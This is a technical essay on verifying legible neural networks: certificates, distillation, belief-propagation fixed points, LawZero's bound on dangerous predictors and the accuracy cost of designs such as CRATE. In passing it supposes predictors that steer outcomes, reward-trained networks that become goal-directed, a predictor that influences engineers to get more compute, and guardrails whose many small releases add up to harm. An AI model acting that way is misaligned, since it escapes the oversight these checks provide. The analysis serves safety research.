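For an annealed controller, the assumption concerns leakage, the total difference between the memory vector and the intended one, which has a 1 for the current state and zeros elsewhere. Let μ be the smallest lead that the right action has over any other when there is no leakage. Leakage of ε can reduce the lead by at most ε. Rounding can shift each of the two competing scores by up to ρ, which takes away another 2ρ. The network always chooses the right action if

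μ > ε + 2ρ

at every step of every valid run.

After annealing, the largest probability in every column of the interpreter's matrices was above 1 − 2.4 × 10^−7, so μ is almost 1. But if the intended state lost 2.4 × 10^−7 of its probability at every step and never regained any, it would be down to half after about 2.9 million steps, and the leakage would be 1, which is enough to use up the lead. Controllers of this kind matched runs five times as long even before annealing, so the leak evidently doesn't build up this way in practice, but nobody has proved that it can't.

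A builder can replace the largest entry in each column with exactly 1 and the others with 0. The network then carries out the extracted table, and the proof applies to it directly. For controllers without probabilities, the builder can run the table instead of the network.

Training is also less reliable than the certificates. Only two of nine training set-ups for decimal multiplication produced controllers that passed all the tests.

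### Distilling a large network into an aligned one

A builder who has a large, capable network with no algorithmic structure may want a readable version of it. Distillation can help by building a smaller network that reproduces the larger one's outputs. Le and Weber (2026), in *Towards Distillation Guarantees under Algorithmic Alignment for Combinatorial Optimization*, give conditions under which distillation can turn a large network into a graph network whose layers match the steps of an algorithm.

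The method applies to algorithms in which every node holds a single bit and updates it for l rounds. The update rule is a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions about other bits and about the graph. The method assumes that, for every path from the top of the tree, the result of running the algorithm with only that path as its rule is already a weighted sum of the large network's internal activations, with small weights.

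The method then searches for the paths, starting with short ones. It tests whether a weighted sum of the activations predicts each path's answer, keeps the paths that pass, and extends them by one question at a time. Finally, it joins the surviving paths into the tree that agrees best with the large network. With probability at least 1 − δ, this tree disagrees with the large network on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from the same distribution as the samples.

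The target's structure matters. For example, checking whether a path of at most two edges connects two given nodes takes two rounds of passing bits between neighbours, but a single decision tree that computes the answer directly from the list of edges must grow faster than any polynomial in the number of nodes.

The guarantee covers average agreement with the large network, so the distilled network may inherit that network's mistakes and may differ from it on rare inputs. Distillation is also efficient only when the number of nodes is small and fixed. The bound on its running time includes a power of 2^(nrl) for n nodes, trees of depth r and l rounds. With six nodes, depth 2 and six rounds, that base is 2^72, or about 5 × 10^21. Le and Weber used a faster approximate search in their six-node experiments, and the distilled networks were 63% to 91% accurate. At depth 2, the large network was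 perfectly accurate, but the distilled one reached only 76% even when the search tried every candidate path.

Tests of the main assumption also gave mixed results. Weighted sums predicted the paths' answers fairly well when the weights could be any size, with an average test error of 0.21 at depth 2. With a strict limit on the size of the weights, which is closer to what the theorem assumes, the error rose to 1.94.

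### Rounding error and the certificates compared

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a proof about exact numbers may not hold for the network as it runs. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's network has a finite number of state changes, so a verifier can rule out rounding errors in them by checking every one on the hardware that will run the network. Rounding can still affect the distances. Single-precision numbers have 24 significant bits, so adding 1 to a distance of 100 million leaves it unchanged, and the network could choose the wrong one of two nearly equal routes. An ordinary program using the same numbers would make the same mistake. Whole-number lengths avoid the problem as long as no total exceeds about 16.8 million.

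Rounding error over a few steps is tiny compared with the error that the chosen-training-set theorems already allow. Rounding matters more for training when the number of steps, K, is large. If training edge lengths double with every step, after about 24 steps a single-precision number can't represent a difference of 1 in the longest length, so the examples no longer determine the weights.

| Method | Supervision needed | Largest case shown | What the certificate covers | Effect of rounding |
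|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite states (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova) | The algorithm's state at every step | 1,600 nodes, after training on up to 16 | The trained network, for any graph | None on states, if the verifier checks them on the same hardware; distances round as in an ordinary program |
| Chosen training set (Nerem and colleagues; Wittig and colleagues) | Correct distances on a few prescribed graphs | 1,024 nodes, for two and three steps | The trained network, for K steps on any graph, within an error bound | Small for a few steps; long training edges exceed the available precision as K grows |
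| Extraction and proof (Papazov and colleagues) | Traces of symbols read, symbols written and moves | Runs of 15.3 million steps for the interpreter and 50 million for addition | The extracted table, for any valid input; the network only under unproved assumptions | None on the table; may change the network's actions if leakage and rounding exceed the lead |
| Distillation (Le and Weber) | A trained large network and its activations | Six nodes | The distilled network's average agreement with the large one | None on the distilled network's updates, which use only bits |

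## Arguing from a known algorithm to the absence of goals

A certificate establishes what a network computes. The claim that the network pursues no goals needs several more premises:

1. The network computes a known algorithm, A.
2. For every query, A returns the posterior probabilities of a stated model.
3. Returning those probabilities expresses no preference over outcomes.
4. Nothing else affects the network's output.

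If all four hold, the network's output depends only on the evidence and the stated model. This conclusion applies only to the network. As Bengio and colleagues pointed out in 2025, a user could make an agent by repeatedly asking a predictor what an agent would do to reach some goal and carrying out the answers. In the lawn model, the grass is wet with probability 0.838 if the sprinkler runs and 0.22 if it doesn't. A short program that queries the network for both probabilities and chooses the sprinkler setting with the higher one has the goal of wet grass. That goal is in the program, and the network gives the same answers as before.

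### What the architecture rules out

The architecture is weak evidence for the first premise. Designers sometimes argue that because the layers pass messages along the edges of a graph, as belief propagation does, the network must be doing something like belief propagation. But a message-passing network can in principle compute almost anything.

To see why, suppose every node has a distinct label and a long vector. In the first layer, each node sends its neighbours a list of its own edges. In the next, it also passes on the lists it has received. After enough layers for information to cross the graph, every node can hold a description of the whole graph. The last update is an ordinary neural network, which can approximate any continuous function of that description if it is large enough. On the four-node road graph, two layers are enough for every node to have all five road lengths. The network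 could then output shortest routes or any other function of the lengths.

Practical networks have short vectors and few layers, so they can compute less than this. Without labels, they can't distinguish some graphs, such as a ring of six nodes from two separate rings of three, because every node in both has two neighbours that look alike. These limits don't rule out goals, because a network can be too small to compute exact posteriors and still large enough to favour an outcome.

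Papazov and colleagues prove that a recurrent controller whose memory holds d numbers can exactly reproduce any d-state machine that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited grid. Such machines can carry out every computation that a computer can, so knowing that a network is a recurrent controller does not rule out any of those computations.

The first premise therefore needs evidence about the trained weights. Architecture still matters because it determines how hard that evidence is to get. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's networks had few enough states for a person to check every transition. An unrolled solver with 32 learned numbers has little room for a second procedure, although even two numbers can encode a shortcut, as they did in the solver with a step of 4.5.

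### Errors that lean the same way

Most certificates allow some error, and a limit on its size doesn't restrict its direction. Suppose a network makes 10,000 forecasts, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and people act whenever the forecast is at least 0.5. If every forecast is too high by 0.01, people act in about 100 extra cases. If a random half of the forecasts are too high by 0.01 and the rest are too low by 0.01, people act in about 50 cases where they shouldn't and fail to act in about 50 where they should. The maximum and average sizes of the errors are the same in both cases, but only the first pattern of errors systematically increases how often people act.

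Small effects can also add up. In the 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues, a guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a threshold. Suppose the harm starts at a probability of 0.1% and 100 answers each raise its log-odds by 0.05. If the effects add, the probability ends at about 13%, even though every answer passed a threshold of 0.06. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many acceptable releases could combine like this, and they treat the safety of the whole sequence as a separate assumption that someone has to check for each deployment.

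A verifier can check whether a network's errors lean in one direction by averaging them with their signs kept. On problems small enough for exact sums, the average signed error is 0.01 for the first network and typically about 0.0001 for the second. This test can detect a general lean but may miss one that affects only rare queries.

Knowing the algorithm helps here because its errors often have a known cause and direction. In the triangle, belief propagation overestimates A because A's own evidence returns to it. If a network that supposedly follows belief propagation underestimates A there, something else must be causing the error.

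### Known algorithms that pursue goals

Many well-understood algorithms don't return posteriors at all, and some of them are planners. Value iteration, a standard method for choosing actions, gives each state s a value and repeatedly updates it:

V(s) ← max over actions a of [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)].

R is the reward for taking action a in state s, P gives the probability of each possible next state, and γ is a number up to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. In 2016, Aviv Tamar and colleagues built this calculation into a neural network called a value iteration network. One layer computes the expression in brackets for every action, and taking the maximum over the actions gives the new values. The network repeats these steps, and its final part uses the values to choose an action.

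Each step of such a network corresponds to a step of a textbook procedure, so the network can be read in much the same way as an unrolled solver. It is also goal-directed by design, since it chooses moves based on the outcomes they lead to. Training can set R, so the goal may be learned.

On the road graph, value iteration is Bellman-Ford with the signs reversed if each reward is minus the length of a road, S is the destination and γ is 1. The values of A, B and C are then −3, −1 and −4. A network could output these numbers to report distances, or use them to plan a trip to S by picking the next road. The same certificate would cover the arithmetic in both cases, so the verifier also has to check what the output represents.

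A person can read the goal of a legible planner. If training had added a penalty of 2 to the road between A and B, the planner would send travellers from A directly to S, even though the route through B is shorter. The verifier would find the penalty in R.

The universal interpreter that Papazov and colleagues extracted and proved correct raises a different problem, because it runs any program written on its grid. If that program is a chess engine, the interpreter plays to win, and the proof of correctness still holds. A verifier who relies on such a proof also has to know which programs can be written on the grid.

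Inference networks have a version of this problem when people can phrase queries freely. Someone could ask for the most probable plan given that a goal is achieved, and the correct posterior would be a list of good plans. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that sampling high-probability plans might resemble reward maximisation and bring back some of its risks. The risk is much lower for a network that accepts only evidence about a fixed set of variables, such as whether the grass is wet, because no input can change which calculation it performs.

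Good predictions about people require a model of how they plan. Bengio and colleagues argue that an exact posterior can contain models of malicious agents without being a malicious agent itself, because its answers don't depend on what happens when someone uses them. If the evidence supports the idea that such an agent exists, the posterior should assign a high probability to the harm the agent would cause, which would make a guardrail more cautious.

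### Learned numbers that favour an outcome

A network that computes exact posteriors may still favour an outcome through the model it uses. If a designer trains the legible rain network on all nine queries with a doubled penalty for missing rain, the lowest penalty comes from setting the prior probability of rain to 1/3 instead of 0.2. On a wet morning, the network then reports 0.784, which is the exact posterior under the model it has learned.

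Almost any answer can be an exact posterior of some model. For example, observing wet grass multiplies the odds of rain by 0.909/0.125, or about 7.3, so 0.99 is the posterior probability of rain if the prior is 0.932. The premise that A returns a model's posteriors therefore rules out almost nothing unless the model is specified independently of the network.

A bias in the rain prior is easy to detect. Over 1,000 nights with a true rate of 20%, the standard error of the observed rate is about 0.013, so a learned value of 0.333 is more than ten standard errors too high. In larger models, a bias can be spread over many numbers. If ten independent factors each raise the odds of "yes" by about 7%, together they double them. With 1,000 roughly evenly split observations behind each factor, a 7% deviation is only about one standard error, so no single factor would look suspicious, but the sum of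 the ten deviations is about 3.5 standard errors from zero. The verifier should therefore add up the deviations that favour the same outcome, which requires knowing which outcomes to test.

Some deviations are innocent. For example, the triangle's factor came out at 1.94 instead of 2 because training adjusted it to make up for belief propagation's errors. Factors that involve hidden variables, such as the learned filters in Nabarro and colleagues' networks, are even harder to check because there is no record of the values they should match. So when the algorithm is legible, the search for a bias moves to the learned numbers, but it is still not easy.

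### Four variables and three answers

The output may depend on more than the algorithm and the model. For example, four yes-or-no variables, A, B, C and D, have a factor between every pair that is worth 4 if the two are equal and 1 if they differ, and no variable is observed. The two combinations in which all four variables agree score 4^6 = 4,096 each, the eight in which one differs from the other three score 64 each, and the six with two yeses and two noes score 16 each, for a total of 8,800. Swapping "yes" and "no" everywhere leaves every score the same, so the exact marginal of each variable is 0.5.

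In belief propagation, a pair factor that receives odds r passes on odds of (4r + 1)/(r + 4). Each variable multiplies the messages from two of its neighbours before passing them on to the third. If every message from a factor has the same odds m, a fixed point must satisfy

m = (4m² + 1) / (m² + 4), which is the same as (m − 1)(m² − 3m + 1) = 0.

The solutions are m = 1, 2.618 and 0.382. A variable's belief is the product of three messages, so its odds are m³, which gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.947 and 0.053. The starting messages determine which solution the algorithm reaches.

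| Iteration | All messages start at odds of 1.01 | At exactly 1 | At 1/1.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.507 | 0.500 | 0.493 |
| 10 | 0.546 | 0.500 | 0.454 |
| 20 | 0.745 | 0.500 | 0.255 |
| 30 | 0.938 | 0.500 | 0.062 |
| Settled | 0.947 | 0.500 | 0.053 |

A small lean shrinks by two fifths, in log-odds, when it crosses a factor. But each variable adds the leans of two incoming messages, so the total is multiplied by 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 each iteration until the messages settle. The lean started as a 1% difference in odds that had nothing to do with the evidence or the model.

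This gap affects some of the certificates for belief propagation networks. Kuck and colleagues' BPNN-D layer keeps exactly the fixed points of belief propagation, so it has all three, and a verifier can't determine from a proof about fixed points which one the network will output. Training for accuracy may even favour a lopsided one. The Bethe approximation of Z is about 3,906 at the even fixed point and 4,556 at each of the other two, while the true value is 8,800. A network trained to estimate Z would therefore have a lower loss at 0.947 or 0.053 than at the correct marginal, with equal losses at those two.

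This matters for the Scientist AI because Bengio and colleagues want each query to have exactly one right answer. The exact posterior meets this requirement here, since 0.5 is the only correct answer, but approximating the posterior with belief propagation reintroduces a choice between answers.

#### Ensuring a single answer

For some models, a verifier can prove that belief propagation has only one fixed point. If a pair factor equals f when its variables agree and 1 when they differ, with f above 1, any difference in log-odds shrinks to at most (f − 1)/(f + 1) of its size when it passes through the factor. In the four-variable graph, each outgoing message adds up two incoming ones, so a difference between two sets of messages is multiplied by at most 2(f − 1)/(f + 1) per iteration. This is below 1 whenever f is below 3, and all starting messages then lead to the same answer, whatever the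 evidence. In the triangle, f was 2 and each variable passed on only one neighbour's message, so differences shrank to a third of their size or less at every step.

When this check fails, the builder can make the starting messages, the order of updates and the stopping rule part of the specified algorithm. Every query then has one answer, but that answer may be inaccurate. For example, when the evidence for A is only 1.01 to 1, the exact marginal is 0.502, but belief propagation that starts with all messages at 1 settles at about 0.95.

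Another check uses symmetry. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues defined a consequence-invariant predictor as one that gives the same answer to a question and to its relabelled version, for any relabelling of future events that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. If the four variables lie in the future, swapping "yes" and "no" is such a relabelling, so an invariant predictor must give "A is yes" and "A is no" the same probability, 0.5. Sun and colleagues' FE-NBP network treats a variable's values alike, so it also stays at 0.5 if all its messages start at 1. If they start at random values, its answer may drift above or below 0.5.

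Bengio and colleagues use a point that moves one step left or right at a time to show what this property prevents. The published forecast influences the chance of a step to the right, so any forecast between 1/4 and 3/4 is correct once published. A predictor could choose among these forecasts to steer the point towards position 10 from both sides, but an invariant predictor can't, because any pull towards 10 must have a mirror-image pull towards −10. It could still steer the point towards zero, because that behaviour is its own mirror image. The protection also depends on how many such symmetries the world has, which they leave open.

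#### Answers that make themselves true

In the case of the moving point, several answers are correct because the forecast affects the event, so even exact inference would leave a choice. The same can happen with the lawn. Suppose the gardener sows grass seed and runs the sprinkler whenever the forecast gives at least an even chance of a wet lawn. If the network publishes 0.838, the sprinkler runs and the lawn is wet with probability 0.838. If it publishes 0.22, the sprinkler stays off and the probability is 0.22, so either forecast would be correct.

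The Scientist AI avoids this because it is trained to estimate what the probability would be if the system published a given number. The answer is 0.838 if that number is at least 0.5 and 0.22 if it is lower, so each question has a single answer. Someone still has to decide which forecast to publish. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a rule that ignores the consequences, such as choosing the forecast that commits the least about the future. A later paper by Bengio and colleagues also allows rules that consider consequences, such as preferring the forecast with the lower probability of harm, provided the rule is explicit and people audit it. Both approaches put the choice in ordinary code outside the predictor, where a verifier can read it.

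### Training by reward

A network's training history matters only for behavior that a proof about the network doesn't cover. If the proof covers the output for every input, the network computes the same function however it was trained. But if the proof covers only the fixed points, training can still determine which of them the network reaches.

Suppose a company trains the four-variable network with a reward each time a customer acts on a "yes" forecast. Training can raise the starting messages slightly above 1, which moves every answer from 0.5 to 0.947 and leads more customers to act. The network still passes a check that its messages have settled at a fixed point of belief propagation. But it now gives these answers because they get customers to act, which is goal-directed behaviour, even though the network contains nothing resembling a plan.

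The company would get a similar result by training two networks without any reward, one with starting messages above 1 and one with them below 1, and releasing the one that customers responded to more. For this reason, Bengio and colleagues extend their ban on feedback about consequences to the rule for choosing among saved versions of the network. They allow later observations into the dataset for a new training run, but only as ordinary records of what happened. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) adds that the ban must also cover anticipated effects. A predictor trained to reduce its own future errors could do so by influencing engineers to give it more computing power.

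The level of concern also depends on what the reward measures. Schutz and colleagues' reward-trained reasoners received credit for better solutions to graph problems inside a computer. This training gives them a preference about the solution but no information about how people respond to their outputs. This reward is a weaker reason for concern than one based on customers' behaviour, but it still rules out the simple argument that the network only estimates probabilities.

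### LawZero's bound on dangerous predictors

LawZero's case doesn't require anyone to know which algorithm the trained network follows. It rests mainly on how training works. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues start from a harmful event H that the designer specifies, such as the system escaping human oversight. They call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than a set limit, compared with a system that never answers. The exact posterior supplies the probabilities for this comparison. Their theorem is

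P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Both terms refer to loss bands, which are groups of predictors with nearly the same training loss. R_shell is the largest fraction of randomly initialised predictors in any one band that are dangerous. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply a band's dangerous fraction, at any point during training.

The bound follows because the trained network is in some band at any step, and the chance that it is dangerous, given the band, is at most C_bad times the initial fraction for that band, and therefore at most C_bad × R_shell. Averaging over the bands can't raise this limit. If R_shell were 10^−12 and C_bad were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion. If C_bad were 10^12, the bound would be 1, which rules nothing out.

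#### Why the two terms might be small

The argument for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Bengio illustrates this in his talk with the game of Go. If only one move in a hundred is good enough and a player needs about 100 such moves, random play succeeds with probability 0.01^100, or 10^−200. The 2026 paper applies similar reasoning to a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Harming 100 users might require the guardrail to miss 100 dangerous replies for each of them. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given error and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all 10,000 is 10^−20,000.

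An appendix replaces the assumption of independence with a geometric argument, which treats a predictor's errors on a million queries as a direction in a million-dimensional space. If 10,000 of those dimensions matter for the harm, then for a random direction they hold on average 1% of the total squared error, and the chance that they hold 2% or more is at most about 10^−850.

The argument for a moderate C_bad is that training has no signal favoring dangerous predictors. The loss depends on fixed data, so training could concentrate on dangerous predictors only by accident, if some feature that affects training, such as gradient size, were common among them.

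The independence and random-direction assumptions are the weakest part of the case. A neural network answers all its queries with the same weights, so its errors tend to be correlated. One learned habit, such as underestimating the risk of politely worded requests, could cause thousands of the chatbot guardrail's errors. Bengio and colleagues state that their theorem does not assume independence and that the 1% is only illustrative. Their refined bound includes a term for how far real initial networks depart from the idealised spread, and they acknowledge that harmful errors could be much less rare if they lie along directions that many networks share. How large these effects are in a real network is an open question.

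Formally, the theorem requires only that C_bad is finite. LawZero's full safety case also depends on several other conditions:

- The training objective must reach zero only at the exact posterior.
- Training must not use the consequences of the predictor's answers.
- The prior and the data must be neutral.
- The exact posterior must itself be safe behind the guardrail over a whole deployment.

Bengio and colleagues say nobody can directly compute C_bad or R_shell in practice. Random networks almost never have a low loss, so sampling them at random reveals little about the low-loss bands that matter. Searching for dangerous predictors within a band could show that R_shell is large, but failing to find any wouldn't prove it is small. A stricter limit on acceptable harm also makes more predictors count as dangerous, which can weaken the bound.

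For readers who doubt the limit on C_bad, the paper offers a weaker result. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the exact posterior, so deploying it becomes as safe as deploying the posterior. This requires no assumption about how training changes the dangerous fraction, but it doesn't guarantee that a network is safe at any particular stage of training.

#### What legibility could add

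A certificate is about one finished network, unlike the bound. A complete certificate that the network returns the posterior would make both C_bad and R_shell unnecessary for that network. The verifier would still have to show that the prior and the data are neutral and that the posterior is safe behind the guardrail.

A partial certificate could be combined with the bound. Suppose the bound puts the probability that a network is dangerous at no more than one in 1,000, and a check catches 99% of dangerous predictors while passing nearly all the safe ones. A network that passes the check then has at most about a one in 100,000 chance of being dangerous. This holds only if nobody trains against the check or keeps retraining until a network passes, since either could favour the dangerous predictors that the check misses.

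Making the network smaller and easier to read can also increase R_shell. In the rain network, raising the prior from 0.2 to 0.333 moves all nine answers towards rain. A coordinated bias therefore takes one change instead of nine, and many possible networks with slightly imperfect loss will lean towards rain. The argument that coordinated errors are rare doesn't apply to a network with six learned numbers, so its safety has to rest on someone reading them. Reading every number in a large network is impractical, but the argument from rarity is more useful there. For networks of intermediate size, reading the numbers and arguing from rarity may both be of limited help.

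### An audit of the rain network

The legible rain network is small enough for a verifier to check every premise. These are the exact probabilities of rain for its nine queries.

| | Sprinkler unobserved | Sprinkler on | Sprinkler off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass unobserved | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Grass wet | 0.645 | 0.236 | 0.818 |
| Grass dry | 0.025 | 0.012 | 0.026 |

1. Fix the model before looking at the network. The six probabilities should come from records of the lawn. Some will be less certain than others. With 1,000 nights of records, the figure of 0.99 for wet grass after both rain and the sprinkler rests on only about 20 nights.
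2. Compare the learned numbers with the records, first one by one and then together. A rain prior of 0.333 fails immediately. If several numbers are slightly off, add up the deviations that make rain more likely.
3. Compare the network's answers with the exact ones. Here the verifier can run all nine queries and also confirm that the second layer holds 0.1818 and 0.1000 on a wet morning. With a hundred variables, this step would need a certificate.
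4. Look at the signs of the remaining errors. Rounding should produce tiny errors. If all nine answers were too high by 0.001, the verifier should find out why, even if 0.001 is within the agreed tolerance.
5. Make sure that each query has one answer. The network doesn't iterate, so it has no starting messages that could affect the result. It can still divide zero by zero. If the gardener sells the sprinkler and someone sets its probability to 0, a query that assumes the sprinkler ran has no defined answer, and the network should decline to give one.
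6. Check whether any input can act as an instruction. The inputs here are two settings with three options each, so no query can contain a program or ask for a plan.
7. Look for steps that choose among outcomes. The network only multiplies, adds and divides. It has no table of rewards and doesn't pick the action with the highest value.
8. List everything else that could change the output, such as extra weights, random numbers, memory of earlier queries and the surrounding code. The verifier can rebuild the network from its six numbers in a few lines of code, then run the queries on both versions in several different orders.
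9. Find out how the network got its numbers. The training examples should be simulated mornings with equal penalties for both kinds of error. If someone trained several networks, ask how they chose this one. Once the verifier has checked all nine answers, this history can't reveal a hidden influence on them, but it can explain a distorted prior.
10. Ask whether publishing an answer could change the event. A forecast of rain doesn't affect the weather. A forecast of a wet lawn may affect whether the gardener runs the sprinkler, so a version of the network that answers that question would need an explicit rule for choosing among self-fulfilling forecasts.

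## What these networks give up in capability

The rain network can be audited because it has only six learned numbers and nine possible queries. On a harder task, a builder who wants similar assurance may have to accept lower accuracy than an ordinary network would reach, and the legible network may handle a narrower range of tasks. Someone also has to supply its algorithm, its model of the world and often a record of every intermediate step, which an ordinary network doesn't need. A design can do well on one of these measures and badly on others. ALISTA, for example, matches the accuracy of a network with millions of weights, but it only does sparse coding.

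### Why a built-in model needs less data

The lawn example shows how structure can improve accuracy. Suppose the records cover 1,000 nights, and the query is the probability that it rained, given wet grass and a running sprinkler, which is 0.236. About 84 of the nights match the query, so a network that learns the answer from those nights alone estimates it with a standard error of 0.046. The legible network instead learns six probabilities, and it can use all 1,000 nights to estimate how often it rains. Its standard error is about 0.018. The network without a model would need about 6,700 nights to be as precise.

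All of this advantage comes from assuming that rain and the sprinkler are independent. Suppose the gardener looks at the sky first and runs the sprinkler on 2% of rainy nights and 12% of dry ones. The sprinkler still runs on 10% of nights overall, so the six probabilities stay the same and the legible network still outputs 0.236. The correct answer is now 0.049. More records only bring the network's output closer to the wrong number, while the estimate from matching nights is already within about 0.024 of the correct answer after 1,000 nights.

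The belief propagation experiments showed the same pattern. The more constrained networks did better when there were few training graphs, and the less constrained ones did better when there was plenty of data or the factor graph was badly wrong.

Monga and colleagues argue that unrolled networks for imaging need less training data because they have fewer parameters. They warn that generic networks can do worse than traditional methods when good examples are scarce, as in medical scanning. They also accept that a generic network with enough data can often overcome a poor physical model. Having few parameters is therefore an advantage only when the physical model is roughly right.

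Structure also helps on inputs larger than those in training, because a correct rule for one step is correct at any size. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's finite-state networks made no errors on graphs a hundred times larger than their training graphs, and they are the clearest case in which the more constrained network is better. The advantage depends on the task having an exact step-by-step rule.

### Scans and error-correcting codes

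An image deblurring test by Melnyk and Neumayer gives a rough estimate of how much accuracy a network loses in exchange for a single mathematical guarantee. Limiting how strongly the learned denoiser could amplify changes in its input raised the squared error by about 22%.

Comparing whole networks is harder, because the successful unrolled ones contain large generic parts. In 2020, Anuroop Sriram and colleagues built an unrolled network that reconstructs MRI scans from incomplete measurements. It outperformed a standalone U-Net, a common image-to-image network, on the public fastMRI benchmark, but each of its steps also contains a U-Net. The result is good evidence for adding a measurement-fitting step to a large learned network. It doesn't show how much accuracy would remain if the cleaning step were small enough to read.

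On short error-correcting codes, a less constrained design, the transformer decoder, made clearly fewer errors than belief propagation with learned weights. Yoni Choukroun and Lior Wolf introduced this decoder in 2022. A transformer alternates between attention, in which each element gathers information from the others, and a small network applied to each element separately.

The transformer still has some structure, though. Its inputs are the strengths of the received signals and the results of the parity checks, neither of which depends on which codeword the sender chose. It therefore keeps the codeword symmetry that makes weighted belief propagation easier to verify. The parity checks also determine which elements may attend to one another. But the design gives up the message equation, so a verifier can no longer check whether a message correctly summarizes the evidence behind it.

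Both designs scale poorly to long codes. Tasdighi and Yousefi pointed out that weighted decoders remain impractical for codes of tens of thousands of bits. A transformer with one element per bit and one per check would need 24,000 elements for a code of 20,000 bits and 4,000 checks. Each layer would then have to process 576 million pairs of elements, unless the code's sparse connections allowed it to skip most of them.

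### CRATE, a transformer derived from an objective

Some researchers have tried to get a transformer out of an optimisation algorithm, so that the architecture behind most modern language and image models would have a mathematical reading. The best-known result is CRATE, the Coding Rate Transformer, from *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023). Its input is a set of N tokens, vectors that each stand for a patch of an image or a piece of text. Each layer is meant to be one step towards minimising

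Rᶜ(Z) − R(Z) + λ‖Z‖₁,

where the columns of Z are the tokens. R estimates how many bits it takes to describe the tokens to within a precision ε:

R(Z) = ½ log det(I + (d / Nε²) ZᵀZ),

with d the length of a token. Two identical tokens (1, 0) and (1, 0) need about 0.79 bits at a precision of 1, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) need 1 bit, because knowing one of the identical tokens helps to describe the other. Rᶜ adds up the same kind of count after projecting the tokens onto each of several learned subspaces. Minimising the whole expression makes tokens compact within the subspaces, keeps them spread out overall and sets many of their entries to zero.

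A CRATE layer has an attention block and a sparsification block. An ordinary attention head uses separate matrices to compute each token's query, key and value. A CRATE head uses one matrix U for all three, and the columns of U are a basis for that head's subspace. The head projects the tokens onto the subspace, compares them there, and adds to each token a weighted average of the ones similar to it.

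The second block is one step of ISTA, the sparse-coding solver. It treats the tokens as inputs to explain with a learned square dictionary D, and it replaces negative coefficients with zero:

new Z = max(Z + ηDᵀ(Z − DZ) − ηλ, 0).

Back-propagation on an ordinary task, such as classifying photographs, sets U and D in every layer. The objective above determines the form of the layers but isn't part of the training loss.

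#### Whether the layers lower the objective

The evidence conflicts on whether a trained CRATE minimises the objective its designers derived it from, which a verifier would want to know. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a book on such networks, reports that each layer of CRATE lowers both the compression term and the sparsity measure. *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models* (2024) tested the attention step without the sparsification block and found that this step raises the compression term it is supposed to lower. The paper traces this to an approximation in the derivation.

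A small example shows how that can happen. Suppose all the tokens have the same component z along a head's only direction. At a precision of 1, describing them takes ½ log₂(1 + z²) bits, so lowering the bit count requires shrinking z. But the attention block adds a positive multiple of the tokens' average, which is z, so z grows. If z is 1 and the multiple is 0.1, z becomes 1.1 and the count rises from 0.50 to 0.57 bits.

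The two findings may be compatible, since a full layer also contains the sparsification block and each trained layer has its own subspaces. Either way, deriving a layer from an objective doesn't guarantee that the layer improves that objective.

*Attention-Only Transformers via Unrolled Subspace Denoising* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) justifies the same attention step differently. It assumes that each token belongs to one subspace and carries noise from the others. It proves that under certain conditions each layer multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio by 1 + ητ, where η is the step size and τ is a threshold on the attention weights. If ητ is 0.1, the ratio grows about tenfold over 24 layers.

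However, the theorem covers an unusual kind of attention that discards every weight below a threshold τ, where τ is more than one half. Each token's weights add up to one, so at most one can remain, and under the theorem's assumptions it is the token's weight on itself. In the proof, then, tokens amplify their own signals without exchanging information. The trained networks in the experiments use ordinary soft attention and learned subspaces, so the guarantee does not apply to them.

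### Accuracy on images

The derived networks are usually tested on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and compared with vision transformers (ViTs), which split an image into patches and process them as tokens. The first CRATE models were less accurate than ViTs. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* lists accuracies of 66.7%, 69.2%, 70.8% and 71.3% for CRATE models of increasing size, against 71.5% and 72.4% for the two smallest ViTs. In the fairest comparison, between models with about 22 million parameters each, the ViT leads by 1.6 points. Making CRATE more than three times larger gained only half a point. The 2023 paper presented CRATE as the most basic version of the design and did not claim that it could compete with the best transformers.

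Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision*, blamed the sparsification block, whose dictionary has one-eighth as many parameters as the corresponding part of a standard transformer. They made three changes and measured the effect of each, pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21K and then fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K.

| Version of the sparsification block | Accuracy |
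|---|---|
| Original CRATE | 68.5% |
| Dictionary four times as wide, with two ISTA steps | 73.8% |
| A separate dictionary for turning the code back into tokens | 75.8% |
| Result added to the tokens instead of replacing them | 76.5% |

The largest gain came from the wider dictionary, which leaves the mathematical reading mostly intact, since the block still takes steps towards solving a stated Lasso problem. The other changes loosen it. With a separate output dictionary D̂, the block no longer rebuilds the tokens from the ingredients it used to explain them. And if the final version took one ISTA step instead of two, it would compute

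Z + D̂ · max(ηDᵀZ − ηλ, 0),

which is the standard transformer's own block, with ηD and D̂ as its two weight matrices. Part of the improvement therefore came from undoing the departure from an ordinary transformer.

The resulting network, CRATE-α, nearly closed the gap. With similar amounts of computation per image, its large version reached 84.6% and a ViT reached 85.2%. For this result, Yang and colleagues gave CRATE-α higher-resolution images than in their other tests. At the same depth, width and patch size, the base version of CRATE-α has 16% fewer parameters than a ViT but needs 47% more arithmetic and processes 38% fewer images per second.

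Some published comparisons overstate the original gap. Yang and colleagues compare CRATE's 70.8% with 84.0% for a ViT of the same nominal size, but only the ViT had pretrained on ImageNet-21K. The 13-point gap could shrink or almost disappear in a matched test, so such figures are hard to attribute to legibility without checking the training data.

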